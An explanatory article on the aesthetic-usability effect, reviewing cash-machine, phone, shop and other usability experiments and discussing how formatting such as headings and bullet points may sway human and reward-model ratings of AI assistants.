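# The aesthetic-usability effect and presentation as a sign of quality: what they imply for ratings of AI assistants

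## What is the aesthetic-usability effect, and how could it bear on ratings of AI assistants?

The aesthetic-usability effect is people's tendency to judge an attractive interface easier to use than an unattractive one that works the same way. Researchers in human-computer interaction first measured it in the 1990s by asking people to rate screen layouts for cash machines, and they have since looked for it in websites, phones and music players. Psychologists and marketing researchers study similar effects, in which an attractive face, attractive packaging or a famous brand can raise people's opinion of qualities they have not checked. The effect is relevant to AI assistants because developers rank and train these systems partly on what people think of their answers, and people see an answer's layout before they weigh its content.

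In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's answers in two forms, plain text and markdown, the light markup that chat products turn into headings, bullet points, bold type and tables. They sampled 100 prompts that people had typed into LMArena, a public website for comparing AI models, and dropped eight as unsuitable. Two human raters saw each pair of answers side by side and chose one or neither. They preferred markdown in 81.1% of the comparisons and plain text in 1.1%, and were neutral in the rest. On a second set of prompts, picked to represent people looking for information ("how do I prepare my home for earthquakes", "is 897 prime?"), they preferred markdown in 84.0% of the comparisons and plain text in 13.5%.

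The study was small, its authors work at Google, and it compared text with markdown only as a side question in a paper about web pages that a model generates on demand. Leviathan and colleagues also do not say that the two versions had the same wording, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. Still, a margin that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The harder problem is interpreting the raters' preference, since headings may have made the answers more useful or only made them look more useful.

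### Apparent and actual usability

Apparent usability is how easy to use people say something looks or is, whether they rate it before trying it or after an hour with it. Actual usability is how well people perform with it, measured by how long they take, how many errors they make, and how many tasks they complete. The aesthetic-usability effect concerns apparent usability. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether attractive design also changes performance.

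The formal definition of usability covers both how well people achieve their goals with something and how they respond to using it. The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where the resources are typically time, effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is the extent to which users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

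ISO divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) explain in *The influence of design aesthetics in usability testing* that testers measure the first two by performance. For effectiveness they can count the share of people who complete a task, and for efficiency they can time people or compare their clicks with the shortest possible route. They measure satisfaction with a questionnaire, so it is itself a rating, and anything that sways ratings can sway it too. A redesign that makes people happier, but no faster or more accurate, therefore raises usability in ISO's sense. So when researchers compare apparent with actual usability, only effectiveness and efficiency should count as actual usability.

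ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. This fits AI assistants well, since the same answer about preparing for an earthquake might serve a homeowner with a free weekend but fail a tenant whose lease forbids drilling into the walls. Effectiveness here would mean that the household ends up with the right supplies and the bookcase fixed in place. Efficiency would be how quickly the reader got this done. A rating collected right after the reader sees the answer can reflect satisfaction, but it comes too early to reflect whether the bookcase stayed up.

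### The halo effect

The most common explanation for the influence of looks comes from research on faces. In *What is beautiful is good*, Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) gave university students yearbook photographs of people whom other judges had sorted into attractive, average-looking and unattractive. The students rated each stranger's personality traits and predicted what sort of life the person would lead, including how competent a husband or wife they would make. They credited the attractive people with more socially desirable traits. Feingold (1992) describes this as a "beautiful-is-good" halo effect, in which one salient good feature raises people's judgements of other, unrelated features. Because the students had only photographs to go on, their ratings correspond to ratings of apparent usability, which people also infer from appearance.

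Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, applied the idea to interfaces and suggested three ways that looks could raise ratings of ease of use. First, people may hold a stereotype that a design with good visible qualities has good hidden ones too. Second, because people perceive beauty first, it may colour what they perceive afterwards, which is the halo effect proper. Third, a pleasing design may improve people's mood and lead them to judge the whole system more kindly. Tractinsky and colleagues offered these as conjectures and said their experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

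The routes differ in how far they mislead people. A stereotype can be right on average. If companies that take care over the screen also take care over the software behind it, a buyer who judges by the screen will do better than chance. A halo or a good mood gives the buyer no such information, because it raises the rating whether or not the software is good.

The halo effect in research on faces also has limits. Tractinsky and colleagues report that a broad analysis by Eagly and colleagues found that people strongly associate good looks with social competence, less strongly with intellectual competence, and not at all with integrity.

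If presentation affected ratings of AI assistants the way looks affect judgements of people, it would raise ratings of pleasantness most, correctness less, and honesty only a little. That would be mildly reassuring, but the analogy is loose. A numbered list with headings resembles the work of someone who has thought a matter through, while a face has no such connection with reasoning, so layout could easily affect judgements of intellect more than looks do. The research method carries over more safely. To learn which judgements presentation affects, a researcher has to ask people to rate each quality separately, because a single overall score wouldn't show which ratings had changed.

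### How people rate AI assistants

Most ratings of assistants are overall scores of this kind. Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Researchers running controlled studies often ask narrower survey questions. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), for example, participants judged ten statements from a chatbot and then rated how reliable its facts were overall, on a seven-point scale from −3 (very unreliable) to +3 (very reliable). These ratings still measure how reliable the chatbot seemed to participants, and someone would have to check the facts to learn how reliable it was.

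Public rankings rely mostly on pairwise votes, in which a person chooses the better of two AI answers shown side by side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes voting at Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model or declaring a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. Of the 137,113 decisive votes in the paper's main analysis, 88.7% came after a single exchange. These voters had read or skimmed the two answers, but few can have had time to act on them. In this respect a vote resembles a rating of apparent usability more than a usability test.

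To turn votes into a ranking, Zilinskas and colleagues, like other analysts, fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests. It assigns each AI model *i* a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes together and rescales them so that a 400-point gap in rating means tenfold odds of winning, or about a 91% chance. A 100-point gap means a chance of about 64%. The formula contains no term for the reason behind a vote. If visitors favour headings, a model that writes many headings gets a higher β, just as it would if its answers were more accurate. Compar:IA and LMArena therefore also offer rankings with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates a model's rank with length and formatting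 held equal.

Researchers who want to know why people voted as they did have to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes one attempt, in which researchers recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 questions from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), with two answers to each question. The researchers told the recruits which answer somebody else had preferred and asked them why. The recruits chose from a list of 21 reasons and picked "other" in only 8.35% of cases. This shows that the list was broad, but not that the recruits' reasons were the original voters' reasons. If a voter liked an answer for its neatness, a stranger may well think the voter liked it for its clarity.

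People's choices also shape the assistants themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train a second system, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If those people prefer formatted answers, that preference can carry through to the assistant.

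Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data it takes to make a reward model favor lists. They removed the examples containing lists from a set of about 72,000 preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that were identical except that one had a list, the model chose the list 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, amounting to 0.7% of the data, and the retrained model chose the list 77.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argued that training an assistant with such a reward model amplifies the preference, because adding a list is a much easier way to raise the score than improving the content. Their reward models were small by current standards, and the added pairs were more one-sided than ordinary human votes. The experiment shows that a small amount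 of biased data can make a reward model favor lists, but not how much of the formatting in commercial assistants arose this way.

In the conversations that *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) examined, ChatGPT's answers averaged between two and three headings, about seven bullet points and more than ten bold passages.

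### What a higher rating can mean

If people rate an answer higher when it has headings and bullet points, the formatting may have helped them. For someone who keeps returning to instructions while securing a house against earthquakes, a numbered list makes it quicker to find the next step and harder to skip one. Some researchers regard this kind of formatting as a skill that models ought to have. *MDEval* (2025), a test of how well models use markdown, asks human experts to choose between two answers as they appear on screen, and treats a better layout as an achievement. Zhang and colleagues call much the same preferences format bias. The disagreement is partly about whether readers understand more, or finish sooner, with the formatted version. Neither votes nor expert preferences can settle that.

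A higher rating can also mean that people enjoy the answer more, with no change in what they learn or how fast. This enjoyment is a real benefit, which ISO counts under satisfaction, but it depends on taste. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum called *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, one user asked for a setting that would make ChatGPT write in paragraphs, and others complained of endless bullet points where they had wanted an email or a conversation.

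The remaining possibility is that people misjudge the content. In reply to the earlier prompt about 897, an assistant could say, in bold and under a heading, that the number is prime, then neatly list the divisors it had ruled out. The answer is wrong (897 is 3 × 13 × 23), but the list makes the error harder to suspect because it looks like the record of a check. This is masking, in which presentation makes people miss, excuse or underrate a real defect. Readers may also make the milder mistake of thinking a correct but thin answer is thorough because it has six headings.

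Letting presentation affect a rating can be a more or less serious mistake, depending partly on what the rater was asked. Visitors to Compar:IA say which answer they prefer, so choosing the prettier one is not an error. A participant rating reliability does make an error by raising a score from +1 to +2 because of bold type, unless answers with bold type really are more reliable.

Votes alone cannot distinguish these cases. Zilinskas and colleagues note that their own data fit two explanations: formatting may sway voters regardless of content, or stronger models may write clearer structure as part of a better answer. They call for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. This is fairly easy with a cash machine, since a designer can move the buttons without changing the machine's functions. It is harder with a written answer, because turning a paragraph into a list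 tends to remove words such as "because" and "unless", which carry part of the meaning. Even a perfect experiment of this sort would show only that presentation affected the rating. To find out whether it did so by helping people or by misleading them, the experimenter would also have to test what they understood, how long they took and which errors they caught.

More than one of these things can happen to a reader at once. A tidy earthquake checklist may help someone find the advice on storing water in a few seconds, please them with its clarity, and keep them from noticing that it never mentions the gas supply. Their vote for it wouldn't show which of these effects led to it.

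## What did the original cash-machine experiments find?

Research on the aesthetic-usability effect began with *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability* (Kurosu and Kashimura, 1995), a short conference paper from Hitachi's Design Center in Tokyo. It reported that the cash-machine layouts people found beautiful also tended to look easy to use. Noam Tractinsky, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, doubted the result and repeated the study three times. Later, he and two colleagues had people operate a simulated machine. Only that last experiment supports the best-known conclusion from this work, that looks affect ratings of ease of use even after people have used the machine.

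### Twenty-six layouts

Kurosu and Kashimura worked for a manufacturer, and their motive was partly commercial. They argued that ease of use is worth nothing to customers if the product doesn't appeal to them enough to buy it. They gave 26 people (nine interface designers, six industrial designers, eight engineers and three secretaries) the same parts and asked each to arrange them on a screen in the way that seemed best, so the layouts differed only in where the parts went. The parts were ten number keys, special keys for thousands and ten-thousands, a yen key, cancel and correction keys, a main display, and a smaller display showing a lady, who on Japanese machines bows while the customer waits.

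Then 252 students, 156 from a design school and 96 from a university psychology course, rated how easy to use and how beautiful each layout looked, on a scale from one to ten. Across the 26 layouts, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.589, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the ratings shared about 35% of their variation. Because 26 layouts is a small sample, the conventional 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.26 to 0.80.

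The design students' and psychology students' ratings correlated fairly well, at 0.783 for beauty and 0.679 for how easy the layouts looked to use, so Kurosu and Kashimura pooled them. The correlation between the two groups' ratings of ease was only a little higher than the correlation between the pooled ratings of ease and beauty.

### The designers' rules

To find out what else made a layout look easy, Kurosu and Kashimura interviewed interface designers and collected seven rules that the designers followed, or thought they followed, to make a machine easier to operate. They measured how closely each layout followed each rule, mostly using distances in centimetres, and compared the results with the ratings of ease. The "inherent usability" in the paper's title refers only to these measurements.

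| Designers' rule | Measure | Coefficient with rated ease |
|---|---|---|
| Put the main display at the upper left, where the eye starts | Distance from display to top left corner | 0.000 |
| Arrange number keys as on a telephone, not a calculator or a single row | Type of keypad | 0.730 (contingency) |
| Group keys by function | Number of key groups | 0.075 |
| Order the special keys from high value to low | Type of sequence | 0.113 (contingency) |
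| Put the number keys on the right | Distance from the 5 key to the right edge | −0.127 |
| Put the yen key at the lower right | Distance from yen key to lower right corner | −0.306 |
| Keep the cancel key away from the number keys | Distance from cancel key to the 5 key | 0.137 |

The minus signs are consistent with the rules. A shorter distance from the yen key to its corner means closer obedience, so −0.306 shows that layouts obeying the rule looked slightly easier to use. But with 26 layouts, a correlation must reach about 0.39 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and none of the five distance and grouping measures did. Kurosu and Kashimura concluded that apparent usability depends more on beauty than on inherent usability, and that looks may sway people even when they are trying to judge function.

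That comparison is uneven because it sets one overall opinion, the beauty rating, against seven separate measurements. The same students rated both beauty and ease from the same picture, and Kurosu and Kashimura did not report combining the measurements into an overall score for how well a layout followed the rules. A distance in centimetres would probably predict rated ease poorly even if the students had ignored beauty.

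The keypad rule doesn't fit the conclusion at all, since its coefficient, 0.730, is higher than the one for beauty. The two numbers are on different scales, though. Keypad type is a category, so Kurosu and Kashimura could not compute an ordinary correlation for it and used a contingency coefficient instead. This starts from a table that counts how many layouts of each keypad type fall into each band of rated ease. The statistic χ² measures how far those counts depart from what one would expect if keypad type and rated ease were unrelated, and the coefficient is

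C = √(χ² / (χ² + N)),

where N is the number of layouts. C has no sign and cannot reach 1 (for a table with four rows and four columns its ceiling is 0.866). In a small table it is also well above zero by chance. With 26 layouts spread over 16 cells, two unrelated properties would typically give a C of around 0.5.

Tractinsky later published the counts behind the figure. Japanese students rated 13 of the 15 layouts with a telephone keypad in the top two of four bands for ease, and five of the six with a calculator keypad in the bottom two. These ratings agreed with the designers' views. But the students also put all four layouts with the number keys in a horizontal row in the top band. The designers had advised against that arrangement because of the hand movement it requires and because thick glass can make the keys appear out of place. Israeli students rated three of those four layouts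 in the bottom band and the other in the band above it. The coefficient in Israel was 0.671, nearly the same as in Japan, although the two groups held opposite opinions about the horizontal row.

Retellings tend to omit most of this. The students only looked at still pictures, and no one timed a withdrawal or counted mistakes, yet UX Magazine reported that aesthetic appeal was linked more strongly to perceived ease than to "actual ease of use". The paper also didn't report a correlation between beauty and the designers' rules, since it compared each with rated ease.

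Monk and Lelos (2007), in *Changing only the aesthetic features of a product*, point out that the students had only pictures to go on and may have used attractiveness to judge ease of use. They also suggest that the attractive layouts may really have been easier to use. The placement of the keys affects both how a cash machine looks and how far the hand has to travel, and a designer with a good eye may well get both right. In that case, attractiveness would have been a valid cue to ease of use.

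### Three repeat studies in Israel

Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, repeated the study with the original 26 layouts, which Kurosu and Kashimura had sent him. In *Replicating and Extending Research on Relations between Visual Aesthetics and Usability* (2013), he wrote that he mainly wanted to show that the result was either wrong or a product of Japanese culture. He reasoned that the correlation should be lower in Israel because Japan has a long aesthetic tradition, while Israelis are better known for getting things done. He had no research on Israeli taste to support this and admitted that he relied on intuition and his colleagues' impressions.

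Tractinsky translated the labels into Hebrew and replaced the bowing lady, which would have confused Israelis, with an hourglass of the same size. He then projected each layout in a large classroom for about 20 seconds while 104 first-year engineering students rated its ease of use and beauty. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.921, significantly higher than in the Japanese study, although he had predicted it would be lower.

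Each student gave the two ratings one straight after the other, so someone who had just given a layout an eight for beauty might have given it an eight for ease without thinking. The correlation would then partly reflect the questionnaire's design. Tractinsky called this response dependency. To test for it, he showed the layouts to 81 other students in two rounds, in random order, with one question per round. Half the students rated beauty first and half rated ease first. The correlation fell only to 0.832.

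The projector was another worry, because students in a large classroom saw the layouts from different distances and angles. For the last experiment, Tractinsky seated 108 third-year engineering students at personal computers, where they worked at their own pace and again answered the two questions in separate rounds. The correlation between their answers to the two questions was 0.920. Students took an average of 8.68 seconds to judge ease and 7.58 seconds to judge beauty, which at least suggests that they weren't copying one answer from the other.

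Separating the rounds does not fully remove the problem, since a student may remember the earlier score or how much they liked the layout. Tractinsky used a stricter test of whether people treat ease and beauty as different things. If they do, two classes' ratings of ease should agree with each other better than ease and beauty agree within one class. This held in only 5 of 12 comparisons, but in 3 of the 4 that left out the first classroom experiment. He concluded that some bias from the method had affected the first experiment and was gone from the later two. It is also possible that many students were giving roughly the same overall verdict twice.

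Tractinsky found that one visible feature, the number of separate groups a layout divided its keys into, did predict rated ease in Israel. Layouts with more groups looked harder to use, with correlations of −0.462, −0.529 and −0.667 in the three experiments. Usability guides at the time nevertheless recommended separating unrelated controls. The pattern fits a suggestion in *What Causes the Dependency between Perceived Aesthetics and Perceived Usability?* (Schrepp, Otten and colleagues, 2020) that visual clarity explains the link between beauty and rated ease. A layout with a few tidy blocks could seem both prettier and simpler, without either judgement causing the other.

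Tractinsky wondered whether the gap between the two countries' correlations arose because Japanese students had a more discriminating eye or because Israelis were readier to give extreme scores. The Israeli averages did spread much more widely, from 3.5 to 8.5 for beauty in the first experiment, against 5.2 to 6.8 in Japan. A correlation shrinks when the things compared hardly differ. Putting the two ranges into the standard formula for restricted range brings the Israeli correlation of 0.921 down to about 0.60, almost exactly the Japanese figure. This calculation is rough because it uses ranges instead of standard deviations, and it assumes that the Japanese students really saw smaller differences in beauty rather than just avoiding the ends of the scale. Still, it shows that a gap of this size could arise even if both groups linked beauty with ease equally strongly.

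### Why correlations of averages run high

The correlation of 0.92 is high in large part because of how the researchers calculated it. They averaged each layout's scores over all the raters and then correlated the 26 averages. The averaging removed the differences between individual students' opinions.

Suppose a student's rating of a layout has two parts, one that all students share and one that is personal to that student. Let *s* be the shared part's portion of the variation in a single rating, ρ the correlation between the shared views of beauty and ease, and κ the correlation between the personal parts. If *s* is the same for both questions, the correlation in single ratings is

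r₁ = sρ + (1 − s)κ,

and the correlation between averages over *n* raters is

rₙ = [sρ + (1 − s)κ/n] / [s + (1 − s)/n].

As *n* grows, the personal parts cancel out and rₙ approaches ρ. If students mostly disagree (*s* = 0.2), the shared link is strong (ρ = 0.9) and the personal link is moderate (κ = 0.4), single ratings correlate at 0.50. Averaging the same ratings over a class of 104 raises the correlation to 0.88.

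*Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes Hubert and Wainer's observation that correlations between groups tend to be much higher than correlations between individuals. They trace the warning about this to a 1939 article. Treating a group correlation as a fact about individuals is called the ecological fallacy.

The correlation of 0.92 between average ratings might be useful to a bank choosing a layout for all its customers, because it shows whether the layouts people generally find beautiful are also the ones they generally think look easy to use. But it does not measure how much one student's judgement of ease depends on that student's sense of beauty, which is what the halo effect is about. Correlating how much formatting various AI models use with their average ratings would have the same problem.

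Other differences in method also affect these figures. Hassenzahl and Monk (2010), in *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, reviewed 15 papers containing 25 correlations between rated beauty and rated usability, and found that the correlations varied widely. They suspected that the cause was inconsistent methods, such as unsystematic choices of which products to show. Neither 0.589 nor 0.921 can therefore be taken as the strength of the effect.

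### After people used the machine

All of these ratings came from people looking at pictures. Tractinsky and colleagues wanted to know whether the link between looks and perceived usability would hold once people used a working machine, and whether people would still think well of an attractive machine if it worked badly. They simulated a cash machine on a computer and recruited 132 third-year industrial engineering students, who took part for course credit.

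A program first showed each student nine of the Japanese layouts, three that had scored high for beauty in Tractinsky's earlier work, three that had scored low and three in between. Students rated each layout for beauty, ease of use and, as a comparison, the amount of information on the screen. In 1997 Tractinsky had regretted not asking about a quality that should be unrelated to beauty and ease of use, because if all the ratings correlate with one another, the questionnaire itself is probably the cause.

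Each student then worked with a layout chosen from their own ratings. Students in the high-beauty group got the one they had rated most beautiful, those in the low group got their least favourite, and those in the middle group got something in between. The researchers excluded eight people whose ratings of their favourite and least favourite layouts differed by three points or less, which left 124 in the analysis.

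After some practice, each student carried out 11 tasks, such as checking a balance or withdrawing cash. About half used a machine that worked smoothly. The rest used one with deliberate faults, including delays that averaged nine seconds a task, buttons that did nothing on the first press, and one task on which the machine blocked a shortcut. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible so that they would notice the faults. Tasks averaged 23.5 seconds on the smooth machine and 37.5 on the faulty one, about 60% longer.

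Rated beauty and rated ease of use correlated at 0.66 before the students used the layouts and at 0.71 afterwards. Both correlations are across individual students, each rating one layout, so averaging did not inflate them. Ratings of the amount of information correlated only weakly with beauty (−0.26) and ease of use (−0.18), which suggests that the students were reading the questions. This is weak evidence, though, because more information on a screen is neither good nor bad in itself. A student who rated a likeable layout generously on every point would have had no reason to score it higher for information.

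A student's first rating of beauty also predicted the later rating of ease (0.50) about as well as the first rating of ease did (0.48).

The main analysis compared the groups after use, adjusting for how easy each student had expected the machine to be. The machine's looks affected how easy students rated it to use (F = 4.75, p ≈ 0.01). The faults had no detectable effect on ratings of ease (F = 1.38), beauty or satisfaction. Monk and Lelos write in their summary of the experiment that students rated the faulty machines less beautiful, but the published tests do not support that.

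Tractinsky and colleagues called it most surprising that looks had shaped the ratings of usability while actual usability had not.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The experiment partly addresses the concern that attractive layouts might actually be easier to use. Students finished their tasks equally fast with layouts they found beautiful, middling or ugly (F = 0.01), and looks made no difference to the number of errors. For this small set of tasks, then, students who rated the prettier layout easier were not responding to a real advantage in speed.

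The experiment did not detect an effect of the faults on rated ease of use, but it was too small to show that people ignored them. It compared groups of 64 and 60 students on the smooth and faulty machines. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could easily have missed a modest drop in rated ease.

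The faults were also mild, and they slowed people down more than they confused them. Nine of the 14 extra seconds per task were plain waiting, during which the screen could show a "please wait" message familiar to anyone who had used a real bank machine. Students averaged 1.26 mistakes over the whole session, and the faults did not raise that number. Each student used only one version of the machine, so those with the faulty one never saw how quick the other was. A student could reasonably have called the faulty machine slow but easy to use, and the questionnaire had no separate question about speed. A machine that returned the wrong amount of cash, or kept the card, would have been a harder test.

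The experiment also did not demonstrate masking. If good looks hid the faults, the faults should have lowered ratings of the ugly layouts but not the beautiful ones. Tractinsky and colleagues saw a slight tendency of this kind on their graph, where the faulty machine got lower ratings only in the middling and ugly groups. But the tendency was not statistically significant (F = 0.66), so it could easily be noise.

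Assigning students layouts according to their own ratings ensured that people in the high-beauty group found their machine beautiful, which relying on a designer's opinion could not have done. But it also placed people at the extremes of their own scales, and wide differences in beauty raise a correlation, just as the narrow range in the Japanese study may have lowered it. Dropping the eight students who saw little difference between layouts would also tend to raise it. The correlation of 0.66 is therefore probably too high for a layout that someone finds only a bit nicer than another.

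The choice of layout also tied looks to prior opinion. Before using the machine, students in the high-beauty group expected its ease of use to be about 7 out of 10, while those in the low-beauty group expected about 3.6. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but they had measured expectations with a single question, and adjusting for a noisy measurement removes only part of the difference. The rest could look like an effect of beauty during use when it was really the students' first impression carrying over. Under both explanations the students' opinion changed little despite the faults, but the explanations differ on whether looks still affected that opinion while they used the machine.

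Students' ratings did change in one respect. After use, people with beautiful layouts rated them less beautiful, and people with middling or ugly ones rated them more beautiful. Tractinsky and colleagues suggested that familiarity breeds liking, or that people adapt to a system they have to use. Some of the change is regression to the mean. The layout a student scores highest out of nine has usually been scored a little too high by chance, so its second rating tends to be lower, and the lowest-scored layout tends to rise for the same reason. This cannot easily explain the increase in the middle group, so familiarity may have contributed.

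Participants also used the machine only briefly, taking four to seven minutes for 11 tasks at the average speeds, plus practice. By the paper's own account, its results indicate only a short-term influence. A few minutes may be too short for a delay to become annoying, and it is far less time than a customer spends with a bank's machines in a year.

All the participants in the Israeli experiments were engineering students. Tractinsky and colleagues argued that this makes their result more striking, because people with technical training should be unusually good at distinguishing how a device looks from how it works. They also conceded that working professionals might respond differently. Their argument assumes that engineers are less influenced by looks than other people, which the experiments could not test because they had no other participants.

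The layouts remain the hardest limitation to get around. Sonderegger and Sauer note that neither the Japanese study nor its Israeli successors varied the machine's looks independently of its other features. Tractinsky and colleagues introduced the faults by design, but they varied beauty by choosing existing layouts whose keys were in different places. Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, varied the looks and the usability of an online shop separately and found that the looks had no effect on how usable people rated it.

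## Does an attractive interface still seem easier once people have used it?

In most experiments that varied looks and usability separately, an attractive interface did not seem easier once people had used it. They rated its ease of use by how well it worked, and in several cases those who had struggled with it also found it uglier. Some studies that changed only the look of a working product did find higher ratings of ease for the more attractive version.

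### Varying looks and usability separately

To separate the effects of looks and ease of use, researchers usually build four versions of a product: attractive and easy to use, attractive and hard, ugly and easy, and ugly and hard. Each participant uses one. The researchers then compare everyone who used an attractive version with everyone who used an ugly one. This isolates the effect of looks because both groups contain the same mix of easy and hard versions.

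Tuch and colleagues tested this with an online clothing shop and 80 people. According to Grishin and Gillan (2019), in *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, four experts picked ten beautiful websites, the team made an ugly counterpart of each, and participants rated all 20. The team kept the pair with the widest gap in ratings, 4.3 against 2.21 on a seven-point scale. In the main experiment, people looked at a screenshot of their version for ten seconds and rated it. They then found four items, added them to the cart, and rated the shop again.

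The shop's looks did not change people's ratings of its usability, even when they had seen only the screenshot. But after the tasks, people given the hard-to-use version rated its looks lower, and the team's analysis suggests that frustration was the reason. Bargas-Avila (2012), one of the researchers, concluded in the blog post *Is beautiful usable?* that people could tell whether the shop was usable however nice it looked.

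Part of this reversal may come from the questionnaire. One of the scales on which the hard-to-use shop scored lower, "classical aesthetics", measures how clean and clear people find a design, and someone who has just failed to find a jumper could fairly rate it low. This explains less well why ratings also fell on a scale of how stimulating the shop was. Tuch and colleagues claim the reversal only for conditions like theirs, with a strong difference in usability and a medium to large difference in looks.

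Hamborg, Hülsmann and Kaspar (2014), in *The Interplay between Usability and Aesthetics*, found the same pattern with a mobile phone prototype. Each of 88 people completed four typical tasks on one of four versions. The phone's looks did not affect its rated usability, directly or indirectly, but people rated the phone more beautiful when it was more usable. Its looks did affect how appealing people found it and how well it suited the image they wanted to project. With 80 or 88 people, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so both teams could have missed a small effect of looks on rated ease.

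Grishin and Gillan studied what happens as people get used to a product. They built a patient portal for an imaginary medical practice and made some versions harder to use by putting pages behind extra clicks, giving menu items unclear names and shrinking the text. They asked people recruited online to find a blood glucose result, find out what the patient owed and book an appointment, and to repeat these tasks on four consecutive days. After each task, people filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Complete data came from 117 people.

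Participants rated the easier portal more usable (F = 11.3, p = 0.001), and usability ratings rose over the four days (F = 12.3). Looks had no detectable effect on those ratings (F = 0.70, p = 0.41), on the first day or later. There was also no sign that ease of use affected how attractive a portal seemed, since people found the hard portal about as attractive as the easy one.

In the longest of these experiments, 110 students and staff operated a fully automatic coffee machine in a laboratory once a week for seven weeks (Sauer and Sonderegger, 2022, *Visual aesthetics and user experience*). The machine had either its original design or a covering that people in a pilot study had liked least. To make a harder-to-use version, the researchers turned the display to full brightness, which washed out the contrast, and replaced labels such as "Espresso" with numbers. People rated the easier machine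 more usable (F = 7.27) and more attractive (F = 5.05). The machine's appearance made no difference to rated usability (F < 1), and that did not change over the seven weeks.

None of these four experiments showed that an interface's looks affected how easy people rated it to use, but in three of them its usability affected how attractive people rated it.

### Experiments in which looks did raise the ratings

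Monk and Lelos used can openers because people own them, understand them at once and can open a tin with them in a laboratory. They bought two each of four models and painted some of the handles to make a pretty and an ugly version of each model. Three of the pretty ones were metallic red, and three of the ugly ones were blotchy pea green. Twenty students tried either the four pretty ones or the four ugly ones on empty tins, without seeing the other set. On a five-point scale of ease of use, the pretty ones averaged 3.13 and the ugly ones 2.53.

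The result was weaker with older people. At a drop-in centre in York for people over 60, 32 visitors rated the can openers before and after using them. Pretty and ugly versions scored almost the same for ease, 2.98 and 2.87. The paint also had less effect on how attractive these visitors found the can openers, perhaps because the researchers had picked the colours using students' ratings. Another 32 visitors rated only ease of use, so that nobody could simply repeat a beauty score. This time the pretty versions scored higher, 3.08 to 2.80, but the difference came mainly from the cheapest model. Its pretty version had enamelled handles and its ugly version had bare ones, so the paint might have changed the grip a little as well as the look.

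The clearest positive result comes from a study of two simulated phones, one attractive and one ugly, that worked in exactly the same way. The psychologists Sonderegger and Sauer gave one phone to each of 60 pupils at a Swiss secondary school. The pupils sent a text message and changed a setting to hide their number. They rated the attractive phone more usable than the ugly one, 6.14 against 5.32 on a seven-point scale, and using the phones did not narrow the gap.

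A longer questionnaire after the tasks gave a similar result, 6.13 for the attractive phone and 5.19 for the ugly one. Two of its items cover whether the interface is pleasant and whether the person liked using it, so an ugly phone should score lower on those. But the gap was just as wide on the six items about usefulness, such as whether the phone was simple to use and easy to learn (6.29 against 5.32).

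These ratings may not have been mistaken. Pupils with the attractive phone also finished faster and made fewer errors, so by the end they had some reason to call it easier. But the gap in ratings already existed before they began, when they had no such reason. Sonderegger and Sauer also concede that the attractive phone may have looked like one sold in shops, and the ugly one like an unfinished design. The pupils may therefore have been responding to familiarity, although their comments afterwards did not suggest it.

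*How a Rounded Aesthetic Translates Beauty to Function and Prosociality*, a more recent experiment, tested a much subtler change by comparing rounded with angular corners on the buttons, cards and menus of an app for splitting restaurant bills. The 187 students clicked through 11 screenshots, spending at least five seconds on each, and imagined paying their friends, but they never used the app. They rated the rounded version more attractive, 5.00 against 4.30 out of seven. In the published analysis, rounded corners also had an indirect effect on rated ease of use. They raised attractiveness, and students who found the app more attractive also found it easier, partly because they found it warmer.

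This is weak evidence that rounded corners make an app seem easier. The researchers randomly assigned the corners but not how attractive or warm each student found the app, so the later steps in the chain are based on correlations between answers to one questionnaire. Another route in the same analysis, through warmth but not attractiveness, had a small estimated effect in the opposite direction. The combined estimate for all the indirect routes was 0.16 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.37, which includes zero).

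### How looks could change a rating

Tractinsky and his colleagues suggested that a beautiful interface might seem more usable because of a halo effect, a stereotype or a better mood. The later experiments give some evidence on each.

A halo should spread to qualities that have nothing to do with looks. The phone study partly fits this, because pupils who used the attractive phone gave higher scores for the quality of its information, including whether its error messages told them how to fix problems, although both phones showed the same messages. The coffee machine study was a better test, because participants also drank the coffee and rated it, and the machine's looks had no effect on those ratings.

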